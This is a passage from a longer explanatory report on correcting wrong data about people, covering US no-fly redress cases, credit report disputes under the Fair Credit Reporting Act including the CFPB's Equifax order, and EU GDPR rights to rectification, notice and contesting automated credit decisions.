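The order did not get her back into the United States either. Courts generally cannot review a consular officer's decision to refuse a visa, so Alsup could only require the government to identify the legal grounds for the refusal and tell her she could apply for a waiver. The embassy refused her latest application on 14 April 2014, one day before the agencies certified that they had complied.

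### Redress since 2014

In 2014, another judge went further on disclosure in *Latif*, a case brought by several people who could not fly. According to Papers, Please! (2014), she ruled that travellers refused boarding should learn whether they were on the no-fly list, receive at least a summary of the reasons, and have a chance to rebut them. Since the government changed TRIP in 2015, American citizens and permanent residents who seek redress after a refusal learn whether they are on the list and, as far as security allows, why.

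This would not have helped Ibrahim, who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. It also covers only a small part of the watchlist. The main database holds more than one million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. Confirming someone's no-fly status also does not prove that the other databases are correct.

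The new procedure has also made it harder to bring a case like Ibrahim's. In 2017 the trial judge in *Latif* dismissed the remaining challenge because she could no longer review the TSA's decisions under the revised procedure, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*. *Kashem v. Barr* (Fisher, 2019) upheld the government's victory on appeal. People can still challenge a final TSA decision in an appeals court, but appeals courts normally work from the agency's written record, whereas Kelley's mistake came to light because he had to answer questions under oath.

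Courts have been less willing to let the government end a case by removing a name from the list. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued in 2013 and learned in 2016 that he was off the no-fly list. A Screening Center official later declared under oath that Fikre would not be put back on it "based on the currently available information". The official also maintained that the original listing had followed the rules.

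The U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in Yonas Fikre's case argued that his removal from the No Fly List left nothing to decide. The appeals court had disagreed because the government had neither explained nor repudiated the listing, and so could list him again for the same reasons. In March 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the case could continue. Fikre alleges that he is still on the selectee list and still faces extra screening, as Ibrahim did the day after she was removed from the No Fly List.

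TRIP remains the main way to challenge a listing, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO recommended that agencies make redress more accurate, timely and transparent. Citing GAO's work, the security news site HSToday reports that some Americans have remained on the watchlist after the reasons for listing them no longer applied.

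## Credit reports in the United States: how disputes and corrections travel

Someone who finds an error on their credit report can start a correction with a letter, whereas Rahinah Ibrahim spent years in court before American agencies searched their databases for an error about her. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 normally gives a credit bureau 30 days to check a disputed entry. It also has rules for passing the correction on to other bureaus and to lenders who saw the wrong version.

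The Act deals with four parties: consumers; furnishers, such as banks and debt collectors; the bureaus; and the users who buy reports, such as lenders, employers and landlords. The three national bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. In *Shelby Roberts v. Carter-Young, Inc*, the appeals judge Quattlebaum (2025) explains that furnishers take part because a threat to someone's credit record encourages repayment.

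### One false default, step by step

In the invented case, the benefits agency deleted the woman's debt in June. By then a collector had reported a default on the remaining $1,900, and a lender had refused her a car loan. Suppose the collector reported the default to all three national bureaus, and one of them receives her dispute on 10 June.

Section 611 of the Act sets most of the time limits, and the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025) reprints it in full. Section 623 sets out the furnisher's duties, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) summarises in a guide for businesses.

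| Step | Time limit | Section |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau sends the dispute to the collector, with all relevant information from the woman | 5 business days after receiving it | 611(a)(2) |
| The collector investigates and replies | The bureau's own time limit, normally 30 days | 623(b) |
| The bureau finishes its "reinvestigation" and keeps, corrects or deletes the entry | 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends relevant new information | 611(a)(1) and (a)(5) |
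| The bureau sends her the result and a revised report | 5 business days after finishing | 611(a)(6) |
| The bureau describes how it checked the entry, if she asks | 15 days after her request | 611(a)(7) |

The bureau therefore has until 10 July to investigate. If she sends the agency's letter on 25 June, the bureau may take until 25 July, unless it has already found the entry wrong or unverifiable. It must delete or correct an entry that it finds wrong or unverifiable, and it must delete the entry if the collector does not answer in time. The bureau can end the investigation early if it reasonably considers the dispute frivolous, for example because she supplied too little information, but it must then tell her why within five business days.

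The credit bureau rarely investigates a disputed debt itself. *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, a January 2025 enforcement order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, describes the procedure at Equifax. Equifax sends most disputes about debts to the furnisher through e-OSCAR, an electronic platform it owns with three other credit bureaus. The message contains one or two numeric codes for the type of dispute, sometimes a short text, and any documents from the consumer. The furnisher replies with a two-digit code that means the entry is accurate, should be changed or should be deleted, and adds new account details if necessary. Equifax then updates the file or leaves it unchanged. The process is almost entirely automated, and the furnisher has no way to explain what it checked.

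In the invented case, the collector would probably check its own file, which still shows 1,900 dollars because the agency told nobody about the deletion. The collector could truthfully reply that the entry matches its records. Only the agency's letter or a call to the agency would show that the debt no longer exists.

If the collector confirms the debt, the woman can add a statement to her file. If the bureau helps her write the statement, it may limit her to 100 words. Later reports that contain the entry must include the statement or a summary of it. The Act does not provide a general freeze, so the default remains visible throughout the dispute. Shelby Roberts, the tenant whose lawsuit Quattlebaum decided, had expected the label "disputed" to protect her from the effects of a debt on her report, but realised when she looked for a new apartment that it might not.

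### How a correction reaches other files

If the collector does call the agency and learns the truth, section 623(b) requires it to send the correction to every bureau that received the entry, so the woman does not have to dispute the same default three times. Section 611(a)(5)(D) requires the national bureaus to run an automated system for reporting such corrections. Under section 623(a)(2), a furnisher that discovers its own mistake without a dispute must also promptly correct what it sent.

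These duties depend on what the furnisher finds. If the collector never answers and the first bureau deletes the default for that reason, nobody has found the default inaccurate, so the collector has no finding to pass on to the other two bureaus. The woman would have to contact them herself.

In January 2025, the CFPB took action against American Honda Finance over a failure to send corrections. The company had promised customers that it would report their car loans as current while they deferred payments during the pandemic, but it reported some as late. It also left errors in place after discovering them. Honda agreed to pay $10.3 million to consumers and a $2.5 million penalty, according to Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi (2026), in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*.

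A deleted entry can also come back, because furnishers regularly send new data and a file that still contains the old default could restore it. Under section 611(a)(5)(B), a bureau may reinsert a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. The bureau must then tell the consumer in writing within five business days and name the furnisher. Section 611(a)(5)(C) also requires bureaus to have reasonable procedures to prevent deleted items from reappearing without this certification.

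Victims of identity theft have a faster remedy. Section 605B gives a bureau four business days to block an entry after the victim sends proof of identity, an identity theft report, a list of the entries to block and a statement that they did not make the transactions. The block works much like a freeze. Once the bureau notifies the furnisher of the theft, the furnisher must have procedures to avoid reporting the entry again (section 623(a)(6)) and may not sell the debt or place it for collection (section 615(f)). The woman in the invented case cannot use this remedy because the false debt came from an agency's software, not identity theft.

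Section 611(d) deals with users who have already read the wrong report. After a deletion, the consumer can ask the bureau to notify anyone who received the entry within the previous six months, or within two years if they wanted the report for employment purposes. If the bureau deletes the default on 10 July, the woman can have it notify the lender that refused the loan in April, but she has to ask and name the lender. Under European data protection law, the organisation that shared the data generally has to inform recipients itself.

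### The refused loan stays refused

The lender that receives this notice does not have to act on it. The Act does not require it to reopen a refusal that relied on a wrong report, and a correction does not lower the interest rate on a loan the borrower has already taken out at a higher rate because of the error.

Section 615(a) of the Act does require a user that refuses credit, insurance or a job wholly or partly because of a credit report to give the consumer an adverse-action notice. The notice identifies the bureau, gives any credit score the lender used and the main factors behind it, and explains that the bureau did not make the decision. It also tells the consumer that they can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute its contents.

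This notice may be the only way the woman learns of the default, so she needs it to contest the entry. The notice does not give her a right to have the refusal reviewed. She can apply again once the bureau has corrected her file, but the price of the car or the interest rate may have changed by then.

Before employers reject someone because of a report, they must send a pre-adverse-action notice with a copy of the report and a summary of the person's rights. This gives the applicant a chance to point out a mistake before the decision is final.

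Lenders might reasonably be treated differently from employers because they make far more decisions, often within seconds, and because a refusal may also depend on income or debts that have since changed. But a lender could be required to reconsider an application without being required to approve it. The bureau can already notify the lender of the deletion, and rerunning the application with a corrected report would cost little.

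Later defaults are harder to repair. If the woman misses a credit card payment in May because the tax authority has kept her refund, the card company will report the missed payment accurately. As with the Dutch couple's credit registration, a right to correct errors would not help her.

### How often the reports are wrong

The best-known accuracy study is the Federal Trade Commission's report to Congress of December 2012. In it, 1,001 people reviewed their reports from the three national bureaus with a trained helper and disputed anything that looked materially wrong. Researchers compared the reports and scores before and after the disputes. About 26 percent of participants identified a possible material error, and 21 percent had at least one report changed after a dispute. For about 5 percent of participants, the correction raised the score enough to move them into a better risk category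 for a loan.

Bureaus also delete entries that furnishers fail to verify, so a change does not prove there was an error. The study could also miss errors, because a furnisher may wrongly confirm an entry. In a follow-up published in 2015, the Federal Trade Commission questioned 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. Nearly 70 percent of them still believed some of the disputed information was wrong, and half of those planned to give up the dispute.

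The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) estimates, by extrapolating from the 2012 study, that more than 40 million people have errors in their credit reports and more than 10 million have serious ones. The centre, which represents low-income consumers, also cites a 2024 Consumer Reports study in which more than a quarter of participants found serious mistakes. Participants identified these mistakes in their own files, which is a weaker test than a dispute followed by a correction.

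Complaints to the CFPB have grown much faster than any plausible rise in errors. The agency received just over 150,000 complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2019. In 2025 it received about 5.8 million, or 88 percent of all its complaints, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). One reason is that the complaint form has let people name up to four companies at once since 2017. Someone who names all three national bureaus over one false default adds three complaints to the total.

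### The findings against Equifax

Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month. The CFPB found that, since at least October 2017, flaws in this process had left wrong or incomplete information in consumers' files, harming millions of people. Equifax agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has ruled on them.

Some of the trouble began when people described their problem. Equifax's online form offered descriptions for fewer than a quarter of its internal dispute codes, and staff who handled letters and calls were encouraged to use a few generic codes. The accompanying text was sometimes garbled. Equifax also rejected credible documents for lacking details such as a full account number, without telling consumers what it would accept. Its staff did not look at most of the documents people uploaded.

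In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without review, even when it held documents that contradicted that answer. Some people received letters stating both that the disputed entry was accurate and that Equifax had deleted it. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 people that an investigation was still going on after it had ended.

If a person had disputed the same item more than twice within 90 days, Equifax presumed that any further dispute was frivolous unless it contained new information. Equifax had no effective way to check whether the person was disputing the item again because of its own earlier mistake. The history of a dispute was scattered across several systems, so staff had to reconstruct what had happened.

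The same weakness allowed deleted entries to return. Equifax normally suppressed an entry, which removed it from reports but left a trace to block its return. In some cases it erased the entry completely, leaving nothing to compare with new data. Even with a trace, the block usually worked only if certain fields matched almost exactly. If the collector in the invented case sold the $1,900 debt to another company, the buyer could report it as a new entry and get past the block.

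Equifax also made an error that no dispute was likely to uncover. On 17 March 2022 it changed the software that calculated some of the inputs to credit scores. Until 8 April, the software measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one. If a scoring model counts late payments from the past 24 months, a late payment from 25 months ago should no longer count. Measured from a date two months earlier, that payment is only 23 months old and still counts against the person.

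By Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The company sold the wrong scores to lenders and sometimes also sold the wrong inputs, which others could use to calculate more scores. The CFPB concluded that lenders may have offered thousands of people worse credit terms.

The payment history in these people's files could be correct, so anyone who requested a copy to look for the mistake would have found nothing to dispute. The right to have recent recipients notified would not have helped either, because it applies to deleted or disputed items and Equifax had nothing to delete. Repair would have required Equifax to identify every lender that bought a wrong score, and those lenders to reconsider their decisions.

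The order imposed a 15 million dollar penalty, which went to the government, and required extensive changes. Equifax must:

- show consumers all the dispute codes, with examples of useful documents
- question illogical answers from furnishers and track furnishers that investigate badly
- keep a single record of each dispute for three years
- recognise a deleted debt even when another furnisher reports it
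- look at earlier disputes before it dismisses a new one as frivolous

The single record documents where each correction came from. It has to include what the consumer and furnisher sent, what changed in the file and how Equifax resolved the dispute. An Equifax spokesperson told NBC New York that the company had settled to put a long investigation behind it and had invested more than $1.5 billion in technology over the previous few years (*CFPB fines Equifax $15 million for errors on credit reports*).

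### Errors that depend on a legal question

A bureau can easily check whether it has copied a balance correctly, but deciding whether the person owes the money is much harder. Courts have disagreed about how much a bureau or furnisher must do to find out.

In *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023), a woman's credit report showed a large final payment on her car lease. She said she would owe it only if she chose to buy the car. The federal appeals court in New York held that an entry counts as inaccurate only if the error is "objectively and readily verifiable", but that an error can qualify even if it involves a legal question. The court sent her claim back to the lower court for reconsideration.

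Roberts's case, decided in March 2025, applied this test to furnishers. Her landlord had tried to rent her apartment to someone else without giving her the required notice, and she insisted on staying until her lease ended. After she left, the landlord kept her $500 deposit and billed her another $791.14, partly for a new stove. She alleged that the landlord never bought the stove and had invented the charges in retaliation.

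Carter-Young, a collection agency, reported the debt to the three bureaus. According to Roberts's complaint, each time she disputed the debt, the agency asked the landlord whether it was valid and then confirmed it. When she sued the landlord, a manager at the agency asked whether she would withdraw the suit. The entry disappeared only after the landlord settled and told the agency to have it deleted.

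The lower court had dismissed Roberts's claim against Carter-Young because the dispute was legal rather than factual. Quattlebaum rejected that distinction. A furnisher may have to check whether someone has paid a debt, or whether the debt ever existed, even if this raises a legal question. But because furnishers are not courts, they do not have to judge whether a landlord acted fraudulently or in retaliation. Quattlebaum sent the case back for the lower court to decide which of Roberts's allegations met the test.

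The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission had asked for a broader duty. The CFPB's *Roberts v. Carter-Young, Inc* summarises their argument that nothing in the Act lets a furnisher skip investigating a dispute just because both sides have a reasonable case.

Three months later, another appeals court took a narrower view of what bureaus must do. Mary Reyes said that more than $2,500 in charges on her credit card were fraudulent. Citibank held her responsible because someone had used the card's chip, which the bank said nobody could copy, and Reyes still had the card. She stopped paying, and Citibank reported the debt. Equifax asked Citibank about the debt several times and received the same answer. Meanwhile, a lender that had seen her Equifax report refused her a home improvement loan.

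In *Reyes v. Equifax*, Ramirez (2025) held that credit bureaus do not have to investigate whether a debt is legally valid. Reyes had pointed out that the Fair Credit Reporting Act tells bureaus to delete anything that "cannot be verified". Ramirez replied that this applies only to errors that someone could verify objectively. Otherwise, a debt would disappear from the report whenever its validity was in dispute, and lenders would lose information that might be correct.

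That concern is serious, but the ruling protects people least where the facts are hardest to establish. A bureau must delete an entry if the furnisher doesn't answer a simple question about a balance, but it can keep the entry if the question is too difficult for the bureau to answer.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because *Roberts* concerned a furnisher, which usually knows more about the debt, while *Reyes* concerned a bureau. The verifiability test is spreading, and the law firm Troutman (2026) notes that courts apply it to a bureau's initial reporting as well as to disputes. In July 2026 the Tenth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, considered a case in which a jury had awarded a man named Ward 500,000 dollars for distress caused by a poor investigation. The court held that a consumer must prove that the information was actually inaccurate. According to the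 law firm McGuireWoods, it also ruled that an uncorroborated claim of identity theft is not enough to show that an investigation was unreasonable.

The McFadden family's bank reported their loan as fully paid, but then refunded the payment to a car dealership and reported the couple in default. The trial court dismissed their suit against Experian because it considered the error too hard to verify. In a pending appeal, Public Citizen, a consumer group that represents the couple, argues that the court misapplied the law.

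Under the test, the woman in the invented case has a stronger dispute after the agency deletes the debt than before. In May, she could only have argued that software had put her summer wages in the wrong weeks. Under *Reyes*, the bureau could probably have refused to check this, because it would have had to compare pay records with benefit rules. From June, she has a letter saying the agency has deleted the debt, which anyone can confirm with one call. The credit dispute system is therefore much better at spreading a correction than at establishing that the original decision was wrong.

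### Mass disputes and credit repair firms

The industry's main complaint is that many disputes are not about errors. Credit repair firms charge people to improve their credit reports. Clark (2025) reports in *Credit Washing Efforts Driving Credit Reporting Complaints* that the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the bureaus, says these firms encourage complaints to remove negative but accurate entries. The method can work because the bureau removes an entry if the furnisher is too busy to answer within 30 days. Lenders then see a better payment history than the borrower has.

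When a consumer sends a dispute directly to a furnisher, the furnisher can ignore it if it reasonably believes that a credit repair firm wrote the dispute. This exemption doesn't apply to disputes that arrive through a credit bureau, and Quattlebaum found nothing in the Fair Credit Reporting Act that lets furnishers screen those before investigating.

The National Consumer Law Center replies that companies flagged only about 3 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties. That figure is probably too low, because a firm that hides its involvement is hard to detect and the CFPB stops some suspicious complaints before any company sees them. But in 2022 the CFPB criticised the credit bureaus for using "speculative criteria" to dismiss complaints as the work of third parties, leaving people without help.

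The bureaus reported giving relief, usually a change to the report, in 1.3 million complaints in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, according to the CFPB. These figures do not show how many reports contained errors, because the bureaus may also have changed accurate entries that nobody defended in time. The bureaus also used different definitions of relief, so the figures are not fully comparable.

### The regulator's change of course

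In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew almost all its guidance on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It said it preferred to apply the Act case by case, and cited changing court decisions and critical comments, according to Kuehn and colleagues, two of whom had represented the industry association in *Roberts*. The agency did not withdraw its opinion on data that are false on their face. The Act's duties did not change, but consumers and companies lost the agency's published interpretation of them.

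Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the CFPB also dropped six enforcement cases it had begun under the Act between 2021 and 2024. The agency continued its lawsuit against Experian, which it accuses of using the wrong dispute codes, withholding documents from furnishers and relying too heavily on their answers. The court has dismissed parts of that case, mostly because the agency sued too late, and the CFPB filed a revised complaint in August 2025.

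In February 2026 the CFPB added warnings to its online complaint form. They tell consumers to take the matter to the credit bureau first and wait until it has finished or 45 days have passed. If the credit bureau reports that the person never filed a dispute, the CFPB will stop processing the complaint, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB soliciting comments on how to improve consumer response intake form* (2026).

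PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports a statement of 24 June 2026 in which the CFPB blames the surge in complaints on credit repair firms, social media influencers, businesses that dispute accurate information and AI tools that may act on a person's behalf. The CFPB now requires people who open an online account to verify an email address and a mobile number. It is also considering a way for bureaus to send back complaints from people who have not disputed the entry with the bureau first.

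The National Consumer Law Center objects that no law requires people to go to the credit bureau before they complain to the CFPB. Section 611(e) creates a special procedure for complaints that follow a dispute, but Congress created the general right to complain separately, seven years later. The Center also points out that some problems, such as a report sold to someone with no right to see it, do not involve an inaccurate entry.

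Requiring people to try the bureau first is reasonable if the bureau can tell who has done so. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) gives reason to doubt that it can. In complaints about inaccurate information or failed investigations, about 90 percent of consumers said they had already disputed the matter with the bureau. Experian's own figures were about as high, but from 2024 to mid-2025 Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37 percent of cases, and TransUnion in about 30 percent. Some consumers may have claimed disputes they never filed, but Equifax's dispute records were so scattered that the CFPB had ordered it to build a single record. A person whose dispute Equifax cannot find may now have their complaint sent back.

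## European data protection law: correcting data and telling those who received it

When an organisation in the European Union corrects data about a person, it normally has to tell everyone it gave the data to, whereas American consumers have to ask for this to happen. The European duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to companies and most public bodies. The duty falls on controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. In the invented case, the benefits agency, the debt collector, the credit bureau and the lender are separate controllers, each responsible for its own record of the debt.

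When a national court asks the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR means, the CJEU interprets the law and the national court then decides the dispute. Five CJEU rulings, on subjects including a refugee register and a telephone directory, help determine who must be told about a correction and who must explain a decision.

### The duties in order

Article 5 requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. They must also be able to prove that they comply. *CHAPTER III*, reprinted by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), sets out the rights a person can use to enforce these duties.

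| Article | What a person can demand | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | A copy of the data, information about recipients, an explanation of certain automated decisions | The controller can refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests |
| 16 (rectification) | Correction of inaccurate data, completion of incomplete data | The person may have to supply evidence |
| 18 (restriction) | A halt to the use of disputed data while the controller checks them | Storage, legal claims, other people's rights, important public interests |
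| 19 (notice) | Notice of the change to each recipient, and the recipients' names | Notice that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| 22 (automated decisions) | Human intervention, a chance to state a view, a right to contest | Only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |

The controller has one month to tell the person what it has done, or up to three months if the request is complex, and normally cannot charge a fee.

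Article 23 allows EU or national legislation to restrict these rights when necessary and proportionate for purposes that include national security, taxation and social security. A terrorist watchlist like the one that held Rahinah Ibrahim's name could therefore be largely exempt, as could some of a benefits agency's records.

### Correcting a false default

Suppose the woman with the invented debt lives in a member state and writes to the credit bureau on 10 June. She encloses the agency's letter and asks the bureau to correct the default and stop using it in the meantime. By 10 July, the bureau must either tell her what it has done or explain why it needs until 10 September.

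While the bureau checks the default, Article 18 allows it to store the entry but not to show it to lenders without her consent, unless an exception applies. This restriction would be useless in credit reporting if a bureau could always avoid it by arguing that lenders need the warning to protect their own rights.

In *Deldits*, the CJEU considered how much proof a controller may demand before correcting data. VP, an Iranian, had obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 because of their transgender identity. VP's medical certificates gave their gender identity as male, but the asylum authority registered them as female. In 2022 it refused to correct the entry because VP had not proved that they had undergone gender reassignment surgery.

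The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), explains that whether data are accurate depends on why the authority collected them. If the purpose was to identify VP, the entry should apparently show the gender VP lived in. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, such as a medical certificate, but not for proof of surgery. *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a digest from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports that the court also objected to the surgery requirement because it was only an administrative practice, and a state can restrict the right to correction only by legislation.

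By this standard, the agency's letter should be enough to prove that the woman owes nothing. The correction also has to fit the error. If the bureau marked the default as paid, lenders would still conclude that she had once failed to pay a debt, so the bureau has to remove the default.

### Finding the recipients

Under Article 19, the bureau must then inform every lender that received the default. The article sets no deadline for these notices, but it also lacks the American six-month limit on how far back they go. The bureau can leave out a recipient if notifying it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and the bureau initially makes that judgment itself.

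The woman can check the bureau's work by asking who received her data. In January 2019, a man asked Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, who had received his. The company, which also passed on personal data for marketing, referred him to a website. After he sued, it listed types of customer, including mail-order advertisers, charities and political parties.

Two Austrian courts considered it sufficient to name only categories of recipient, because the GDPR mentions "recipients or categories of recipient". In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), the CJEU ruled that the person asking chooses between the two. People need to know who holds their data before they can have those copies corrected or sue over them. The controller may name only categories if it cannot identify the recipients, for example because it does not know them yet, or if it proves that the request is manifestly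 unfounded or excessive.

The first of these exceptions could favour controllers with poor records. The GDPR does not expressly require a log of every disclosure, so a bureau might truthfully reply that it does not know who bought a report. It would then have trouble proving it had met its other duties, including the duty to give notice under Article 19.

### When the next data file restores the error

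Article 19 covers those who received the data but not the organisation that supplied it. If the collector's July file still contains the default, the bureau's correction may last only a few weeks.

A Belgian telephone customer asked Proximus, a directory publisher, to stop listing him. Proximus had received his details from his telephone operator, Telenet, and had passed them on to other directories. Proximus changed his status in its database, but Telenet's next customer list overwrote the change.

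In *Proximus* (2022), the CJEU held that the Belgian data protection authority could require Proximus to notify both Telenet, which had supplied the customer's data, and the other directories that had received it from Proximus. Each of them then had to inform anyone to whom it had passed the data. Otherwise, the customer might have had to contact every company himself. The authority could also order Proximus to take reasonable steps to inform the few search engines in Belgium.

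*Proximus* concerned a man who withdrew his consent to the publication of correct data, which the court distinguished from rectification. The court reasoned partly that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and that argument does not apply to a false debt. But it also relied on controllers' general duty to prevent breaches of the GDPR, which covers accuracy too. A bureau that knows the collector's next file will restore a false default does not seem to be taking every reasonable step to keep its data accurate. It should probably have to tell the collector, although *Proximus* did not decide this.

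If every organisation met its duties, the woman would not need to write to the bureau. The agency would tell the tax authority and the collector, the collector would tell the bureau, and the bureau would tell the lenders. However, Article 19 applies to changes made under Articles 16 to 18, which are mostly worded as rights of the person, so an agency that corrects a mistake on its own initiative might argue that it does not have to notify anyone. She would therefore be wise to request the correction in writing.

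### Why the loan stays refused

Once the lender learns of the error, it must correct its own copy, because Article 5 applies to it too. Article 19 does not require it to reconsider the loan. The lender's record that it refused her in April after seeing a reported default is still accurate. The tax authority must also correct its list of debts, but Article 19 does not require it to return her refund.

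National law sometimes fills this gap for public bodies. In Germany, a social security authority must generally withdraw a decision that wrongly denied someone benefits because it relied on incorrect facts, even after the deadline for appeal has passed. The authority then usually pays arrears for up to four years. Private lenders have no comparable general duty, since they are normally free to choose their customers.

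Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a law firm's survey of rulings from 2025, reports that this damage can include fear or annoyance and that the amount does not depend on how much the controller was at fault. The woman would still have to show that somebody broke the rules. The bureau could reply that it had no reason to doubt the default until she wrote.

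### Contesting an automated refusal

Article 22 comes closest to a right to have the refusal reconsidered. It prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or legislation authorises it. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

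If the lender's software refused the loan by itself, the woman can ask a member of staff to look at her application again with the corrected report. The lender does not have to approve the loan, and Article 22 does not specify how thorough the review must be.

If a loan officer signed a refusal after reading a low credit score, the lender could say that a human had decided, and the credit bureau could say that it had only supplied a number. When a bad report from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, led to a woman being refused a loan, SCHUFA said that its customers made the decisions. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret.

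The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would have no duty to explain it, and the bank would not have the information to do so.

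Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on what lenders do with it, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out, and the bureau may not know what they do. The case went back to the German court, which had to establish how much the score had mattered and whether German law authorised it. The court had already expressed serious doubts about the authorisation, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. A successful challenge to the bureau changes only the score, so the woman may have to contest the lender's refusal separately.

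The person scored also needs to know how the bureau reached the score. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was puzzling because her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the company had to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough. A company that believes disclosure would reveal its trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

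The following month, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to alert it to the ruling.

The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote consider this kind of explanation a poor way to discover wrong data. The duty to identify the data used helps the woman more, because those data would include the false default.

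### Whether a prediction can be inaccurate

Suppose the bureau removes the default but leaves the woman's score unchanged, at an estimated 30 percent risk of missing payments. She might want the score corrected as well.

One objection to a right to correct predictions is that a prediction is neither true nor false when someone makes it. If a borrower with an estimated 30% risk of default repays the loan, that does not prove the estimate wrong, since seven out of ten people with the same score should repay. The right could also become a way to overturn any unwelcome judgement. The CJEU addressed a similar concern in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an Irish accountancy exam. A candidate cannot use data protection law to correct his wrong answers, because they accurately show what he knew at the time. He could demand a correction if the examiners had confused his paper with someone else's.

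A score can affect a person more than any of the facts behind it. Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities (2018) therefore apply the right to rectification to scores and profiles as well as to the data used to create them. In their example, a doctor's computer places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The grouping may be statistically correct even if he never falls ill, but he can add a statement with further information.

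The most workable test of a score's accuracy is whether the bureau's own method would produce the same score from correct data. If removing the default lowers the woman's estimated risk from 30 to 8 percent, the old score is inaccurate for its purpose of describing her. A score would also fail if the bureau made an error in calculating it, as Equifax did in 2022.

A borrower has a weaker case if the credit bureau correctly applied a poor method. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling cites a passage in the GDPR's preamble that calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. Regulators are better placed to enforce this than an individual borrower, who cannot compare her score with thousands of others.

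The British data protection regulator's guidance treats a recorded opinion as accurate if the record makes clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. A caseworker's note that the woman "probably concealed her wages" may accurately record what the caseworker thought. But once the agency knows that its software misplaced the wages, the note is incomplete without that fact, and Article 16 entitles her to have it added.

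### Data that has trained a model

A lender may also have used the false default to train a model that assesses later applicants. Correcting the entry in the training data does not change the finished model, because the lender has already calculated the model's parameters from the old data.

A single wrong entry usually makes little difference to a model's estimate, but many can. Suppose a simple model estimates the risk for former benefit claimants from 1,000 past customers, of whom 80 have a recorded default. The estimate is 8 percent. If 30 of the defaults are false, it should be 5 percent. Removing only the woman's default lowers it to 7.9 percent. If the lender refuses everyone above 6 percent, her correction helps nobody, while correcting all 30 would make every former claimant eligible. Many of the people refused never had a false default, so they have nothing to correct under Article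 16, which covers only data about the person making the request.

Regulators differ on whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, do not store any, so people can exercise their rights only over what goes into a system and what comes out. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, said that the answer depends on the model, and that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it is insignificant. It also said that authorities may order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model.

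France's regulator favours retraining a model when this is proportionate and otherwise accepts filters on its output. Retraining a large model for one person can be expensive and change little, but a filter leaves the error in the model. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. A later version that searched the web no longer did so, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

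Lenders often retrain their models, so for an isolated error it may be enough to correct the data before the next retraining. Waiting until then would be too slow after a mass error such as Michigan's 40,000 false fraud findings. A lender that learns of a mass error should test how much the error changed its model and review the applicants it narrowly refused.

### Appeal rights at the end of 2026

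Several newer laws give people rights over automated decisions, but legislators have delayed or replaced some of them before they could take effect.

| Law | Main right | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a right to contest fully automated decisions | In force, with changes proposed |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role in a decision | Rules for the systems it covers delayed to 2 December 2027 |
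| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, human intervention and a right to contest | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 |
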